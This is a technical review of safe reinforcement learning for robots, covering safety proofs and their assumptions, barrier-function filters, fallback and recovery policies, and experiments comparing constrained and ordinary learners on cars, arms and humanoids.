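Now suppose the engineers know that b lies between 0.5 and 1.5. If b is 0.5, the control is weak and u must be −0.4 or lower. If b is 1.5, the control is strong and u must be about −1.46 or higher. Any action between those two values is safe for every possible b, so the engineers can choose a safe action without knowing the dynamics exactly, because they know which way the control pushes and roughly how hard.

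If a few moves then narrow b to between 0.9 and 1.1, the safe range at x = 0.8 widens to between −2 and about −0.23. Most methods of guaranteed safe learning repeat this cycle in more complicated settings. The robot takes an action that is safe for every model still possible, uses the result to rule out some of the models, and has a wider range of safe actions to choose from next.

Safety also depends on the starting position. At x = 0.6, even engineers who know only that b is +1 or −1 can safely try u = 0.05, because the next position will be 0.95 or 0.85, both within the limit. The result reveals the sign of b. A robot can likewise test an unfamiliar pan by raising it a centimetre above the worktop before carrying it across the room.

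*Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (Ray, Nakahira and Kar, 2024) proves a related result for continuous-time motion. If nobody knows how the system moves on its own, measuring its present state is not enough to guarantee safety, even when engineers know exactly what the controls do. Adding a very short record of its recent motion makes a guarantee possible, provided engineers know the direction in which each control acts and can bound its strength. Engineers often know this from the machine's design. For example, a bicycle turns left when the rider steers left.

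These results limit the common argument for safe learning. If the true dynamics were completely unknown, learning on the robot could not be safe, so the third premise would undermine the conclusion. The argument works only for robots whose dynamics engineers partly understand.

### What the guarantees assume

Every guarantee assumes a safe starting point. Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2023), in *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm*, assume that engineers can name some controller settings that are safe, even if they are useless for the task. For a robot arm, settings that barely move it would be enough. Kandel and Moura (2020), in *Safe Zero-Shot Model-Based Learning and Control*, assume only one safe first input, but they also require that safety not depend on following a single narrow sequence of actions, because any experiment would depart from it.

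Even when its dynamics are known, a robot needs a safe place to start if the hazards are unknown. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) studies a robot with known dynamics and unknown obstacle locations. The robot starts in a safe region and visits only places from which it can safely return.

Two recent methods start from a policy that engineers prepare in advance. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, which requires a fallback policy that satisfies the safety constraint under every model of the dynamics that engineers consider possible. SBSRL, the method by Vignola and colleagues that checks a set of candidate dynamics, requires that at least one such policy exists. These policies can come from a simulator or from recorded data, so proofs of safe learning often still need knowledge that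 comes from simulation.

The guarantees also assume a bound on model error. If the policy comes from a simulator, engineers have to state how far the simulator's prediction could be from the robot's actual next state. If the bound is too small, the set of possible models may exclude the true dynamics, and the proof then doesn't apply to the robot.

The remaining assumption is that similar actions in similar states have similar results. Lipschitz continuity expresses this mathematically. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input, for some fixed number L. Suppose an arm passes 10 centimetres from an obstacle with one controller setting, and changing the setting by one unit changes this distance by at most 4 centimetres. Then every setting less than 2.5 units away also avoids the obstacle. Baumann and colleagues use this reasoning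 to expand the set of safe settings after each attempt. After 410 attempts in a simulation of a seven-joint arm, their algorithm had explored the safe settings about as well as an older method that needs much more computation.

Other proofs use a kernel, a function that determines how much the result of one action reveals about the result of another. They assume a known bound on how complicated the true dynamics can be, as measured by that kernel. The bound is harder to interpret than a Lipschitz constant, and no finite number of experiments can confirm it. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, make both assumptions for a robot that learns its dynamics in a single continuous run.

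| Work | Needed before learning starts | Main assumptions | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiffer and Janson | Ranges for a and b, a safe starting controller | One position, one control, linear dynamics | Expected next position at every step |
| Ray, Nakahira and Kar | Direction of each control and bounds on its strength | Lipschitz motion in continuous time | The state at every moment |
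| Kandel and Moura | One safe first input | No switching between different equations | Each step, with a chosen probability |
| Baumann and colleagues | Some safe controller settings | Limits that are Lipschitz in the settings | Every attempt, with high probability |
| Prajapat and colleagues (2025) | A safe region | Kernel bound, Lipschitz dynamics, bounded noise | Every step, with high probability |
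| Wendl and colleagues | A safe fallback policy | Kernel bound, Lipschitz dynamics, Gaussian noise | Expected cost of every episode, with high probability |
| Vignola and colleagues | At least one policy with a margin of safety | Kernel bound, Gaussian noise | Expected cost of every episode, with high probability |

### Safe actions that the robot never discovers

A robot that expands its set of safe policies step by step can miss better ones. Suppose it has to pull a cloth from under a row of glasses. If it pulls very slowly, the glasses move with the cloth. If it pulls faster, they fall over, but if it jerks the cloth away fast enough, they stay where they are. A robot that starts with slow pulls and gradually speeds up will never discover the jerk, because it will stop before it reaches the speeds that knock the glasses over.

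Prajapat and colleagues (2025) guarantee enough exploration only among policies that a continuous chain of safe policies connects to the starting point. Vignola and colleagues prove that SBSRL finds a nearly optimal policy under the same restriction. Their analysis also shows that a large safety margin can cut a narrow connection between two groups of safe policies, and that a smaller margin can restore it.

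Engineers can get around this restriction by supplying a second starting point, perhaps from a simulation or a human demonstration of the jerk. Imitation can therefore help a safe learner find behaviour that cautious exploration would miss. Engineers would still need to show that the second starting point was safe for every plausible model.

The SOOPER theorem has no such restriction and compares the robot with the best policy that meets the budget. One probable reason is that the fallback policy must be random enough to give every permitted action some chance of being chosen. An occasional bad action is compatible with an average budget but not with a strict limit at every step.

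### Barrier functions and safety filters

A barrier function gives each state a number that is positive when the state is safe and falls towards zero near the limit. For a robot approaching a person, the number could be the distance between them. A safety filter based on this function replaces a proposed action when the predicted distance would shrink too quickly, usually with the closest safe action.

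Suppose the rule lets the robot cover at most 20 per cent of the remaining distance in each step:

next distance ≥ 0.8 × present distance

When the robot is 0.30 metres from the person, the filter requires it to stay at least 0.24 metres away at the next step. The following limits are 0.192 and 0.154 metres, so the robot can keep approaching but never reaches the person. The rule makes the robot slow down as it gets closer, without a separate speed limit for each position, and still lets it move fast at a distance.

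These figures assume a perfect prediction. If the predicted distance could be wrong by 0.03 metres, the filter must require a prediction of at least 0.27 metres to guarantee an actual distance of 0.24 metres. The error also sets a distance at which the robot must stop approaching. At 0.15 metres, the rule requires a predicted distance of 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.15 metres, so the robot may stay where it is but come no closer. Doubling the possible error doubles this distance to 0.30 metres, which would prevent the robot from handing someone a cup.

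Underestimating the error is more dangerous. If the filter allows for 0.03 metres but the true error is 0.05, the robot might end its first step 0.22 metres from the person instead of 0.24. If the error were this large at every step and the policy always moved the robot as close as the filter allowed, the robot would touch the person on the seventh step.

Kandel and Moura reduce the margin as the robot learns. Their controller predicts the dynamics with a neural network that starts untrained, and it records the error in each prediction. It then sets a margin large enough to cover future errors somewhat worse than the recorded ones. At first it plans only a short way ahead, because errors accumulate over longer predictions. They applied the method to models of a charging battery and of a car avoiding obstacles. However, the margin depends on past errors, so a long record of accurate predictions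 in free air could make it too small for the first contact with a shelf.

The algorithm by Ray, Nakahira and Kar needs no model of how the system moves on its own. While the barrier function is above a chosen threshold, the ordinary controller runs unmodified. Below it, the algorithm measures the velocity from an instant earlier, which already includes the effect of the unknown forces, and changes the last action enough to move the state back towards safety. This works if those forces are nearly the same an instant later, which may not be true when a foot starts to slip. The motors must also be strong enough to make the correction, so a robot with weak motors needs a higher threshold.

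### SOOPER and the switch to a fallback policy

Wendl and colleagues designed SOOPER for a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) with a cost budget d for each episode. The robot starts with a cautious fallback policy and improves on it over repeated episodes.

After each attempt, SOOPER updates a set of plausible models. For every state s and action a, the set contains all dynamics f that satisfy

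|f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ β σ(s, a)

where μ is the average prediction, σ is the uncertainty and β determines how cautious the set is. A model must satisfy this condition for the new data and for all earlier data, so the set can only shrink.

SOOPER then estimates what the fallback policy would cost from each state. The safest estimate would use the worst plausible model, but finding that model takes too much computation. Instead, SOOPER uses the average model and replaces the cost c of each step with

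c + λ × uncertainty

Wendl and colleagues prove that, if λ is large enough, the resulting total is at least as high as the cost under the worst model.

During an attempt, the learning policy proposes each action. SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the fallback policy. If the total is below the budget, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

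For example, suppose the budget is 10 and a car has already incurred a cost of 4 when the learning policy proposes a fast turn. According to the average model, making the turn and then following the fallback policy would cost another 5, and the uncertainty adds 2. The total is 11, so the fallback policy takes over. After more driving, the uncertainty about fast turns adds only 0.5. The total is now 9.5, and the car may make the same turn. (The example leaves out discounting.)

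The proof of safety follows from this order of checks. At the start, the fallback policy alone meets the budget. Before the robot takes any other action, SOOPER checks that switching to the fallback policy afterwards would keep the expected cost within the budget. Under the stated assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost therefore stays within the budget in every episode throughout learning. The small probability δ allows for the true dynamics never having been in the plausible set, in which case the guarantee may fail in many episodes.

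The learning policy trains inside the average model, where its mistakes do no harm. Whenever it would trigger the fallback policy, the simulated episode ends and the learning policy receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback policy would have earned from then on. Triggering the fallback therefore increases its reward only when the fallback policy is the better choice. The learning policy also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain situations, so the robot collects data that can allow more actions.

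A second theorem bounds the total reward the robot loses while it learns, compared with the best policy that meets the budget. Over N episodes, this bound grows roughly with √N, multiplied by a factor for the complexity of the dynamics. If that factor stays about the same, running 100 times as many episodes raises the bound to 10 times its value, so the bound on the average loss per episode falls to a tenth.

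Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three obstacles made of tyres, and collisions and leaving the track counted as costs, as in the car tests of SPiDR. The fallback policy came from a physics-based simulator of the car. In five repetitions, the car ended up earning about twice that policy's reward, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout. In another five repetitions, the fallback policy came from 25,000 recorded steps of real driving, and the car again improved while staying within the limit.

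This is good evidence that the design can work on hardware, but it does not test the theorem directly. The practical version replaces the mathematical set of models with several neural networks and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Networks trained on the same data can share an error, which their disagreement would not reveal. The published costs are also averages over repetitions, which can hide a single bad crash.

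In simulated tests of SOOPER, Wendl and colleagues tried training without ending the simulated episodes at the switch to the fallback policy. Safety costs remained high in two tasks because the learning policy received no signal that it was triggering the fallback. This supports signaling to a policy during training when a protective device would stop it. They also compared SOOPER with a filter that braked a simulated robot in dangerous situations. Braking kept the robot within its limit, but the robot learned more slowly than with a fallback policy that could already do a similar task.

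SOOPER also tolerated disturbances that its theory does not cover. Wendl and colleagues added random errors of up to 0.25 to commands that ranged from −1 to 1, although the fallback policies had been trained without them. The costs stayed within budget, which the researchers attribute to sufficiently cautious fallback policies.

### SBSRL and sampled models

Vignola and colleagues argue that penalties for uncertainty, like the one in SOOPER, can make a robot too cautious. SBSRL instead draws M candidate models of the dynamics at random and looks for a policy that meets a slightly stricter budget in all of them:

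J_c(π, f_m) ≤ d − Δ for every candidate f_m

J_c is the expected cost of policy π. The margin Δ allows for the difference between the true dynamics and the closest candidate. As data accumulate, SBSRL adjusts any candidate that no longer fits. It does not allow a policy that would hit an obstacle in even one candidate.

The proof requires at least one candidate to be close to the true dynamics everywhere. If each candidate has a probability p of being close enough, the chance that all M candidates miss is (1 − p)^M. With p at 1 per cent, 299 candidates reduce that chance to 5 per cent. But p falls quickly as the number of state variables grows. If the probability is 10 per cent for each variable, p is 1 per cent for two variables and one in ten million for seven. With seven variables, reducing the chance that all candidates miss to 5 per cent would take about 30 million candidates.

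Vignola and colleagues describe their bound as a conservative worst case, and they used far fewer candidates than it requires: 30 in their experiments with a simulated pendulum and a cart balancing a pole. SBSRL stayed within the limits in both tasks, while a version that checked only the average model violated them. The main experiments drew a new random model at each step, a shortcut that the theorem does not cover. The sampling method it covers also produced no violations in a separate comparison.

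SOOPER encourages exploration with a bonus, whereas SBSRL requires each attempt to pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already does so, the requirement has no effect. Once no safe policy can meet the requirement, the robot has little left to learn and the algorithm stops exploring.

The hardware test used a similar race car. Seven numbers describe its position and motion, but SBSRL used a short history of 45 numbers to account for delays in the controls and motion-capture system. Vignola and colleagues first recorded 25,000 steps with a safe but mediocre policy. The car then learned over 75 episodes, in three repetitions. The safety constraint set a limit of 15 on the energy lost in collisions, which allowed light contact with the tyres.

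SBSRL earned more reward than the starting policy and stayed within the budget, while a version that used the average cost estimate instead of checking every model had higher costs. The hardware version used five neural networks as its candidate models, and Vignola and colleagues state that the theorems do not apply to it. Checking several models seems useful even when there are far too few for the proof to apply.

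Both methods divide learning into episodes and need someone or something to return the robot to a starting position. This is quick with a toy car, but in a home every reset could bring a person within the robot's reach. None of the costs in these experiments includes that risk.

### Whether the assumptions fit contact

Critics can object that these proofs assume regular dynamics, while contact makes velocity jump. Suppose a hand moves down towards a rigid table at half a metre per second, and a model predicts its velocity one millisecond later. If the hand starts 0.6 millimetres above the table, it will still be moving then, but if it starts 0.4 millimetres above, it will have stopped. The 0.2-millimetre difference in position changes the velocity by half a metre per second, so the Lipschitz constant must be at least 2,500 per second. This lower bound grows without limit as the two starting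 heights approach 0.5 millimetres from opposite sides.

Kernel methods have a related problem. A smooth kernel treats a robot hand just above the table much like one touching it. After thousands of measurements in free air, the model may predict with high confidence that the hand will keep moving through the surface. The true dynamics at contact, where a mistake could break something, then lie outside the plausible set.

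Real materials are not perfectly rigid, so the hand slows down over a short distance and a finite Lipschitz constant exists. But a large constant makes the guarantee almost useless. With a constant of 2,500 and a safety margin of 0.1 metres per second, one safe measurement would certify only states within 0.04 millimetres of the measured state. Padding and a compliant arm lower the constant, so soft hardware can make safe learning easier as well as reduce injuries.

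In one simulated task, SOOPER learned to make a humanoid walk while keeping its joint angles within a set limit. The humanoid's feet strike the ground at every step, so the method can work even when its assumptions are doubtful. But the task did not limit the force of impacts, which smooth models are most likely to get wrong.

The most direct remedy is a mode-aware certificate, which uses a separate model and safety condition for each mode of contact, such as free motion, sticking and sliding. It has to show that the robot stays safe within each mode and that every possible switch leads to a state that is safe in the next one. For example, suppose a glass can withstand 30 newtons. If the hand has an effective mass of 2 kilograms and the contact a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre, the spring formula for collisions gives the highest safe speed at the moment of contact:

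v = F/√(mk) = 30/√(2 × 50,000) ≈ 0.095 metres per second

The certificate for free motion must therefore guarantee that the hand slows to about 9 centimetres per second before it reaches the glass. If the camera can be wrong by a centimetre, the hand has to slow down a centimetre earlier. If the contact is four times as stiff as expected, the safe speed falls by half.

When the sensors cannot detect whether the fingers are already touching the glass, an action has to be safe in both modes. There may be no such action, as in the example with b = +1 or −1, unless the robot begins gently enough to find out which mode it is in. The number of modes also grows quickly with the number of contact points. If each of four points can be separate, sticking or sliding, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Proofs that account for modes are therefore more realistic for tasks with a few known contacts, such as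 inserting a plug, than for lifting a bowl from a pile of wet dishes. Kandel and Moura avoid the difficulty by excluding dynamics that switch between modes.

### Average budgets and limits at every step

The guarantees for SOOPER and SBSRL cover expected cost, so they permit rare, severe accidents. Suppose a serious injury counts as a cost of 10,000 and happens once in 1,000 episodes. This adds 10 to the average cost per episode, so a robot with a budget of 15 could stay within its limit. At three episodes a day, it would injure somebody about once a year. An experiment of the size that Vignola and colleagues ran would probably not reveal the problem, because a robot with this accident rate has an 80 per cent chance of completing 225 episodes without an injury.

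Engineers could respond by assigning a much higher cost to injuries. If an injury costs a million and the budget is 1, the average can stay within the budget only if injuries happen in at most one episode in a million. But the safety margins in both proofs grow with the largest possible cost. In SBSRL, the margin is

Δ = ζ √n T² C_max/σ_w

where ζ is the distance between the true dynamics and the closest candidate, n the number of state variables, T the number of steps in an episode, C_max the largest cost of a single step and σ_w the size of the random noise. Making an injury 100 times as costly makes the margin 100 times as large, unless one of the candidates is 100 times as accurate. With a realistic number of candidates, the margin could use up the whole budget, and the method could no longer certify any policy.

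Requiring the robot to stay within limits at every step addresses the objection more directly, because a long safe period then cannot make up for one dangerous moment. In the 2025 method by Prajapat and colleagues, the robot plans a short sequence of actions that stays within the limits at each step under every plausible model and ends in a region already known to be safe. The robot carries out part of the plan, updates its models and plans again. It must always be able to return to the safe region but does not have to do so, and it needs no resets.

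The robot also learns from every plan, even when its prediction is wrong. It chooses a plan that would reach an informative state under one of the plausible models. If that model is accurate, the robot reaches the state and collects data there, and otherwise it learns from the difference between the predicted and actual results.

Random noise limits what such a method can guarantee. Prajapat and colleagues assume that the noise never exceeds a fixed size. If the noise instead follows a normal distribution, which has no maximum, a large enough disturbance can push the robot past any fixed limit, even when engineers know the dynamics perfectly. Schiffer and Janson therefore restrict the expected next position tightly enough that a violation is unlikely over the whole run. At 60 steps a second, an hour contains 216,000 steps, so keeping the risk at each step below about one in 22 million is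 enough for a 99 per cent chance of no violation in that hour.

Enforcing safety limits at every step can help a controller learn. In the one-dimensional system that Schiffer and Janson study, a safe controller has to change its behaviour sharply near a limit, and these changes reveal more about the dynamics than smooth control would. If the noise is sometimes large enough to carry the position across the safe range, the performance lost to learning over T steps grows at most roughly as √T. For other noise, they prove only a weaker bound, which grows as T^(2/3). Over a million steps, the two bounds would be about 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. It is not known whether a robot with many joints would benefit in the same way.

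Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both leave limits on individual states to future work. For a household robot, the hardest part may be finding the safe region where every plan has to end. An arm on a fixed base may be safe when it is still and its hand is empty. If stopping is dangerous, engineers would have to prove, before the robot starts to explore, that it can reach a safe state.

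## Experiments that compare safety-aware learning with ordinary learning

Proofs of safety apply only to robots that meet their assumptions, and physical contact often breaks those assumptions. Researchers can instead train the same robot on the same task with and without a safety measure and count the failures. They can count failures during training or in the finished policy, and a method can do well on one count and badly on the other. For example, a robot may break a hundred glasses during training and still learn to handle them very gently.

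### Training with a Lagrange multiplier

Most constrained training turns the CMDP into a search for the policy with the highest single score:

maximise J_r − λ(J_c − d)

Here the Lagrange multiplier λ is the adjustable penalty introduced with the CMDP. The term λd is the same for every policy, so the policy in effect loses λ points for each unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and updating λ from the measured cost.

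Suppose the budget is 25, recent episodes had an average cost of 40, and the step size is 0.01. Then λ rises by 0.01 × (40 − 25) = 0.15. If λ was 1 before, each unit of cost now subtracts 1.15 points from the score.

The robot exceeds its cost budget while λ is still rising from zero. If costly behaviour remains worthwhile until λ reaches 3, and the cost stays at 40, λ takes 20 updates to reach that value. With ten episodes per update, the robot runs 200 episodes at an average of 15 units over budget.

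A step size of 0.1 would need only two updates, but it makes λ more likely to overshoot. The policy takes time to respond to a higher penalty, and λ keeps rising as long as the measured cost is above 25. The robot may then become too cautious. Once its cost has fallen to 20, λ drops by 0.5 with each update until the penalty is too small to discourage high-cost behaviour. The cost can swing around the budget for a long time, violating the constraint whenever it rises above 25.

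### Safety critics and recovery policies

A Lagrange multiplier makes one policy responsible for both doing the task and avoiding harm. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, divided the work between two policies. The task policy pursues only the reward. A neural network called a safety critic estimates the risk of each action it proposes:

Q(s, a) = Σₖ γᵏ × P(first violation after k steps)

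Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and a proposed reach has a 50 per cent chance of knocking over a glass three steps later. The risk is 0.9³ × 0.5, or about 0.36. If the threshold is 0.3, the risk exceeds it and the recovery policy acts instead. That policy has learned to choose actions that lower the critic's risk estimate, such as backing away.

As in SOOPER, the task policy has to learn from these interruptions, so Recovery RL records the action it proposed together with what happened after the recovery policy stepped in. In the task policy's data, reaching past the glass appears to lead to backing away and to earn no reward. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed a simulated task in which it had to pull out one block without toppling others.

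The recovery policy, unlike SOOPER's fallback policy, does not have to be safe in advance. It and the critic learn from recorded violations before the task policy starts training, and both keep learning afterwards. For the navigation tests and the physical robot, the researchers recorded violations by steering towards the nearest obstacle. The block task used 20,000 recorded steps, although 1,000 were enough for good results.

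Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with an ordinary learner and five earlier safety methods on six simulated tasks, with ten runs of each method. They also compared Recovery RL with the ordinary learner and a Lagrangian method on a da Vinci surgical robot, with three runs of each. The robot had to move its tip to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching printed obstacles.

The main measure in the Recovery RL experiments was the number of successes during training divided by the number of violations, with one added to each to avoid division by zero. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and about 3 times on the physical robot. In simulation, the other methods often completed a similar number of tasks but with many more violations.

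The ratio doesn't count the violations in the recorded data, which the ordinary learner did not use. A robot learning in a kitchen would need someone to stage and record collisions first. This may be worthwhile, because a person can stage them slowly and with unbreakable objects, although those recordings would not show how a real glass breaks.

In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The critic had usually detected the danger, but the robot failed to escape it. Certified fallback policies have a similar problem, because detecting a hazard is of little use if the robot lacks the skill to escape.

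### SafeExplorer and falls during training

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler trigger. A recovery policy takes over when the robot's height and tilt are too far from a normal upright position. The permitted region is small at first and grows during training.

SafeExplorer modifies PPO, a widely used RL algorithm that learns from the results of a policy's own actions. Treating the recovery policy's actions as the task policy's own would bias the updates, so SafeExplorer's PPO updates adjust the task policy only for steps that the task policy controlled, while still counting the reward that follows a recovery. SafeExplorer also trains the task policy to imitate the recovery policy, but only in recoveries that prevented a fall.

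Daneshmand and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots: Half-Cheetah, which runs in a two-dimensional plane, and the four-legged Ant and Unitree Go1. Each number below is an average over ten training runs. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) is another standard method for CMDPs.

| Method | Half-Cheetah falls | Ant falls | Go1 falls | Ant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without safety measures | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 | 259 |
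| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 | 1,530 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 | 1,153 |
| Recovery RL, adapted to PPO | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 | 76 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 | 2,698 |

Constrained training nearly eliminated falls during learning on Half-Cheetah, where staying upright is easy. On Go1, the Lagrange multiplier reduced them by only about a quarter, and with CPO the robot fell more than twice as often as with ordinary PPO. Setting a budget for falls does not ensure that the algorithm finds a policy that meets it. Both constrained methods had a budget of 0.05 falls per episode, but CPO ended with 0.96 on Go1, with the robot falling in nearly every episode.

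The adapted version of Recovery RL is not a fair test of the original. It uses SafeExplorer's trigger and recovery policy instead of a learned critic, and PPO is a different kind of learning algorithm from the one Thananjeyan and colleagues designed their method for.

SafeExplorer's advantage over PPO also depends on whether the count includes falls from training its recovery policies. There were 168 of these on Half-Cheetah, 17,723 on Ant and 5,469 on Go1. PPO's total was about 255, 43 and 21 times SafeExplorer's without those falls, and 21.3, 2.0 and 2.8 times with them. Engineers can train a recovery policy in a simulator or a padded rig and use it for several tasks, so the higher figures are relevant when such a policy already exists, but the lower ones are fairer for a robot that has to learn everything itself.

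Daneshmand and colleagues tested the finished policies with the recovery policy switched off. On Ant, SafeExplorer's policies fell an average of 90 times, compared with 939 for PPO's. On Go1, SafeExplorer's policies earned less reward without the recovery policy than with it. The recovery policy still controlled about 5 per cent of steps on Go1 at the end of training, and the researchers recommend leaving it in place permanently.

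A poor recovery policy can be worse than none. On another simulated robot, Walker2D, weak recovery policies led to roughly three times as many falls as PPO did and kept the robot from learning its task. Daneshmand and colleagues advise testing a recovery policy beforehand from states in which the robot would otherwise fall.

### Constrained training of vision-language-action models

SafeVLA applies constrained training to vision-language-action models, which usually learn by imitation first. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), it solves a CMDP with a separate budget for each kind of harm, so a robot cannot make up for frequent collisions by rarely dropping anything. The method also involves writing rules that define unsafe behaviour, looking for situations that provoke it, and turning the rules into training costs. This search matters because a model that seldom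 encounters a hazard has little chance to learn to avoid it.

Constrained training changes what the model tends to do, but it does not block dangerous commands while the robot is running. *VLSA* (2025) makes this objection to SafeVLA and proposes a separate safety layer that requires no retraining. The objection is sound, but the two approaches are compatible. A model that seldom proposes dangerous actions would trigger the safety layer less often.

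*ShieldVLA* (2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that a Lagrange multiplier often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious. It trains a critic to estimate from camera images whether a safe way out still exists. The robot learns to increase its reward where one does, and to recover when it is near unsafe states. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, ShieldVLA's total safety cost was on average 57 per cent lower than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 0.13 higher. Recovery RL also improved the balance between success and safety by separating the task from recovery.

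The critic in ShieldVLA learns from safety scores that a vision-language model assigns using a rubric. This avoids manual labelling, but any harm that the scoring model fails to detect will also be missing from the critic's training. For example, the model may miss excessive grip force, because a picture of a hand around a glass shows little about how hard the fingers are pressing.

*SafeDojo* (2026) argues that model-free constrained training needs too much data and explores unsafely. It instead uses a network to predict future video from the robot's actions, then estimates safety costs from those predictions. The robot can then learn from predicted accidents, provided the predictions are correct. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark focused on the gap between success and safety.

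### SLAC and learning with safer actions

A robot can also learn using a set of actions that includes few dangerous ones. *SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) first trains a network called a decoder in a rough simulation of the room. The decoder turns a simple choice, such as where to move the base or whether to touch the table, into a short sequence of joint commands. During this training, the robot earns reward for controlling different parts of the scene independently and loses reward for large actions, abrupt changes between actions, collisions and excessive force.

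The decoder is then kept fixed while a second policy learns the real task on the physical robot by choosing among the decoder's actions. The second policy needs no separate safety mechanism because the decoder has already learned to avoid most dangerous motions. The simulation does not have to include the task, so there is no need to model how a marker stain comes off a whiteboard. Each simulated room took less than 20 minutes to build.

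Hu and colleagues tested SLAC on a Tiago, a wheeled robot with two arms. They compared it with SERL, which learns joint-level control from scratch on the robot, and RLPD, which continues learning on the robot with the help of simulated data. They also tested a baseline that was trained only in simulation. The three methods that learned on the robot each had 50 minutes per task. The table gives successes in ten attempts after training, followed by the number of unsafe events during training on the robot.

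| Task | SLAC | SERL | RLPD | Simulation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe a whiteboard | 9; 1 unsafe | 0; 8 unsafe | 4; 34 unsafe | 2 |
| Wipe it beside an obstacle | 8; 4 unsafe | 0; 22 unsafe | 2; 37 unsafe | 2 |
| Table task with a tray | 9; 0 unsafe | 0; 6 unsafe | 3; 26 unsafe | 4 |
| Sweep rubbish into a bag | 7; 0 unsafe | 0; 9 unsafe | 0; 33 unsafe | 0 |

Across the four tasks, SLAC caused 5 unsafe events in 200 minutes, compared with 45 for SERL and 130 for RLPD. SERL never completed a task, so its lower count than RLPD's is not evidence of greater skill. The results are single counts with no measure of variation between training runs, so chance could explain the difference between one event and four, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between 5 and 130.

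The poor results of training only in simulation give some support to the case for learning on hardware. However, Hu and colleagues chose tasks that are hard to simulate and deliberately used rough simulations. Training in a more accurate simulator might have worked better, though the simulator would have taken longer to build.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the safety penalties, because SLAC also makes decisions less often than SERL and each of its choices mainly affects one part of the scene. Hu and colleagues removed these features one at a time to measure their effect on learning speed, but did not remove the penalties. The experiment shows that an ordinary learner can cause few violations when it has well-chosen actions, but none of the baselines used constrained training, so it does not show that such a learner would match a constrained one on the same robot.

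### An arm that supports a learning humanoid

A humanoid that learns to walk on hardware will fall, so researchers often hang it from a frame. *Robot Trains Robot* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the frame with a robot arm that supports the humanoid through four elastic ropes. The arm yields as the humanoid moves forwards or sideways, and gradually lowers to reduce support. If the humanoid tilts too far or pulls hard to one side, the arm lifts it back to a starting position.

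The arm is an external limit and also reduces the need for people to step in. The student, ToddlerBot, is 56 centimetres tall and weighs 3.4 kilograms, so even a fall would do little damage.

The researchers trained a walking policy in simulation and then adjusted it on a treadmill. They did three training runs for each version and tested the finished policies at 0.15 metres per second. Support is the vertical force on the arm, and the robot weighs about 33 newtons.

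| Version | Sideways tilt (degrees) | Forward or backward tilt (degrees) | Support (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding arm, gradually lowered | 5.3 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| Arm fixed horizontally | 9.7 | 8.9 | 2.30 |
| Arm always high | 8.7 | 7.2 | 2.40 |
| Arm always low | 11.4 | 6.4 | 3.24 |
| No learning on the robot | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.65 |

The way the arm protected the humanoid affected what it learned. When the arm was fixed, it often dragged the humanoid backwards. With the arm always high, the humanoid came to rely on the support, and its performance collapsed when the arm was lower in the test. With the arm always low, the humanoid fell often early in training and collected poor data. All three versions tilted more than the version that had not learned on hardware, but they needed less support.

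Adjusting the whole policy worked well at first, but performance quickly collapsed. Keeping the policy fixed and adjusting only a short list of numbers that described the robot's dynamics worked better. As in SLAC, limiting what the robot could change made learning on hardware more reliable. Twenty minutes of this practice roughly doubled the walking speed.

These experiments compare different ways of protecting the humanoid. Every version had an arm, and the main measures were steadiness and reward, so the results do not show how many falls the arm prevented. Hu, Shi and colleagues suggest an industrial arm or a crane for larger humanoids. Either would work in a training hall, but not for a robot that keeps learning in a family's kitchen.

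### ContactRL and force during handovers

Avoiding contact is not an option when a robot has to pick a screw from somebody's palm. Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ContactRL*, trained a simulated UR3e arm to do this while keeping the force on the hand below 50 newtons. The reward included 500 points for reaching the object and a safety term that depended on the contact force F:

safety reward = w × (50 − F)

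With the weight w at 1, a touch of 10 newtons earns another 40 points and a blow of 80 newtons loses 30. The hard blow still earns 470 points in total, far more than no contact. The safety term therefore penalises force but sets no limit on it, and the policy's behaviour depends on the weights.

Mulkana and colleagues tested finished policies in 1,000 simulated episodes. Without the safety term, 52 per cent of episodes exceeded 50 newtons. Adding the term with a weight of 1 reduced this to 13 per cent without slowing the robot. Doubling only the weight made the robot too cautious. The final version combined the doubled weight with terms for smooth motion and for slowing down near the hand, and reduced violations to 0.2 per cent.

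The final version of ContactRL also succeeded in 87.17 per cent of episodes, compared with 55.60 per cent for a Lagrangian method and 33.33 per cent for CPO. Its violation rate equalled the Lagrangian method's, but each rate rests on a single violation, too few to rank the two methods. CPO's rate was higher, at 2.41 per cent. These results are evidence against the view that a separate constraint is always better than a penalty. But Mulkana and colleagues chose their weights after comparing five versions of the reward, and constrained training is meant to avoid that kind of search.

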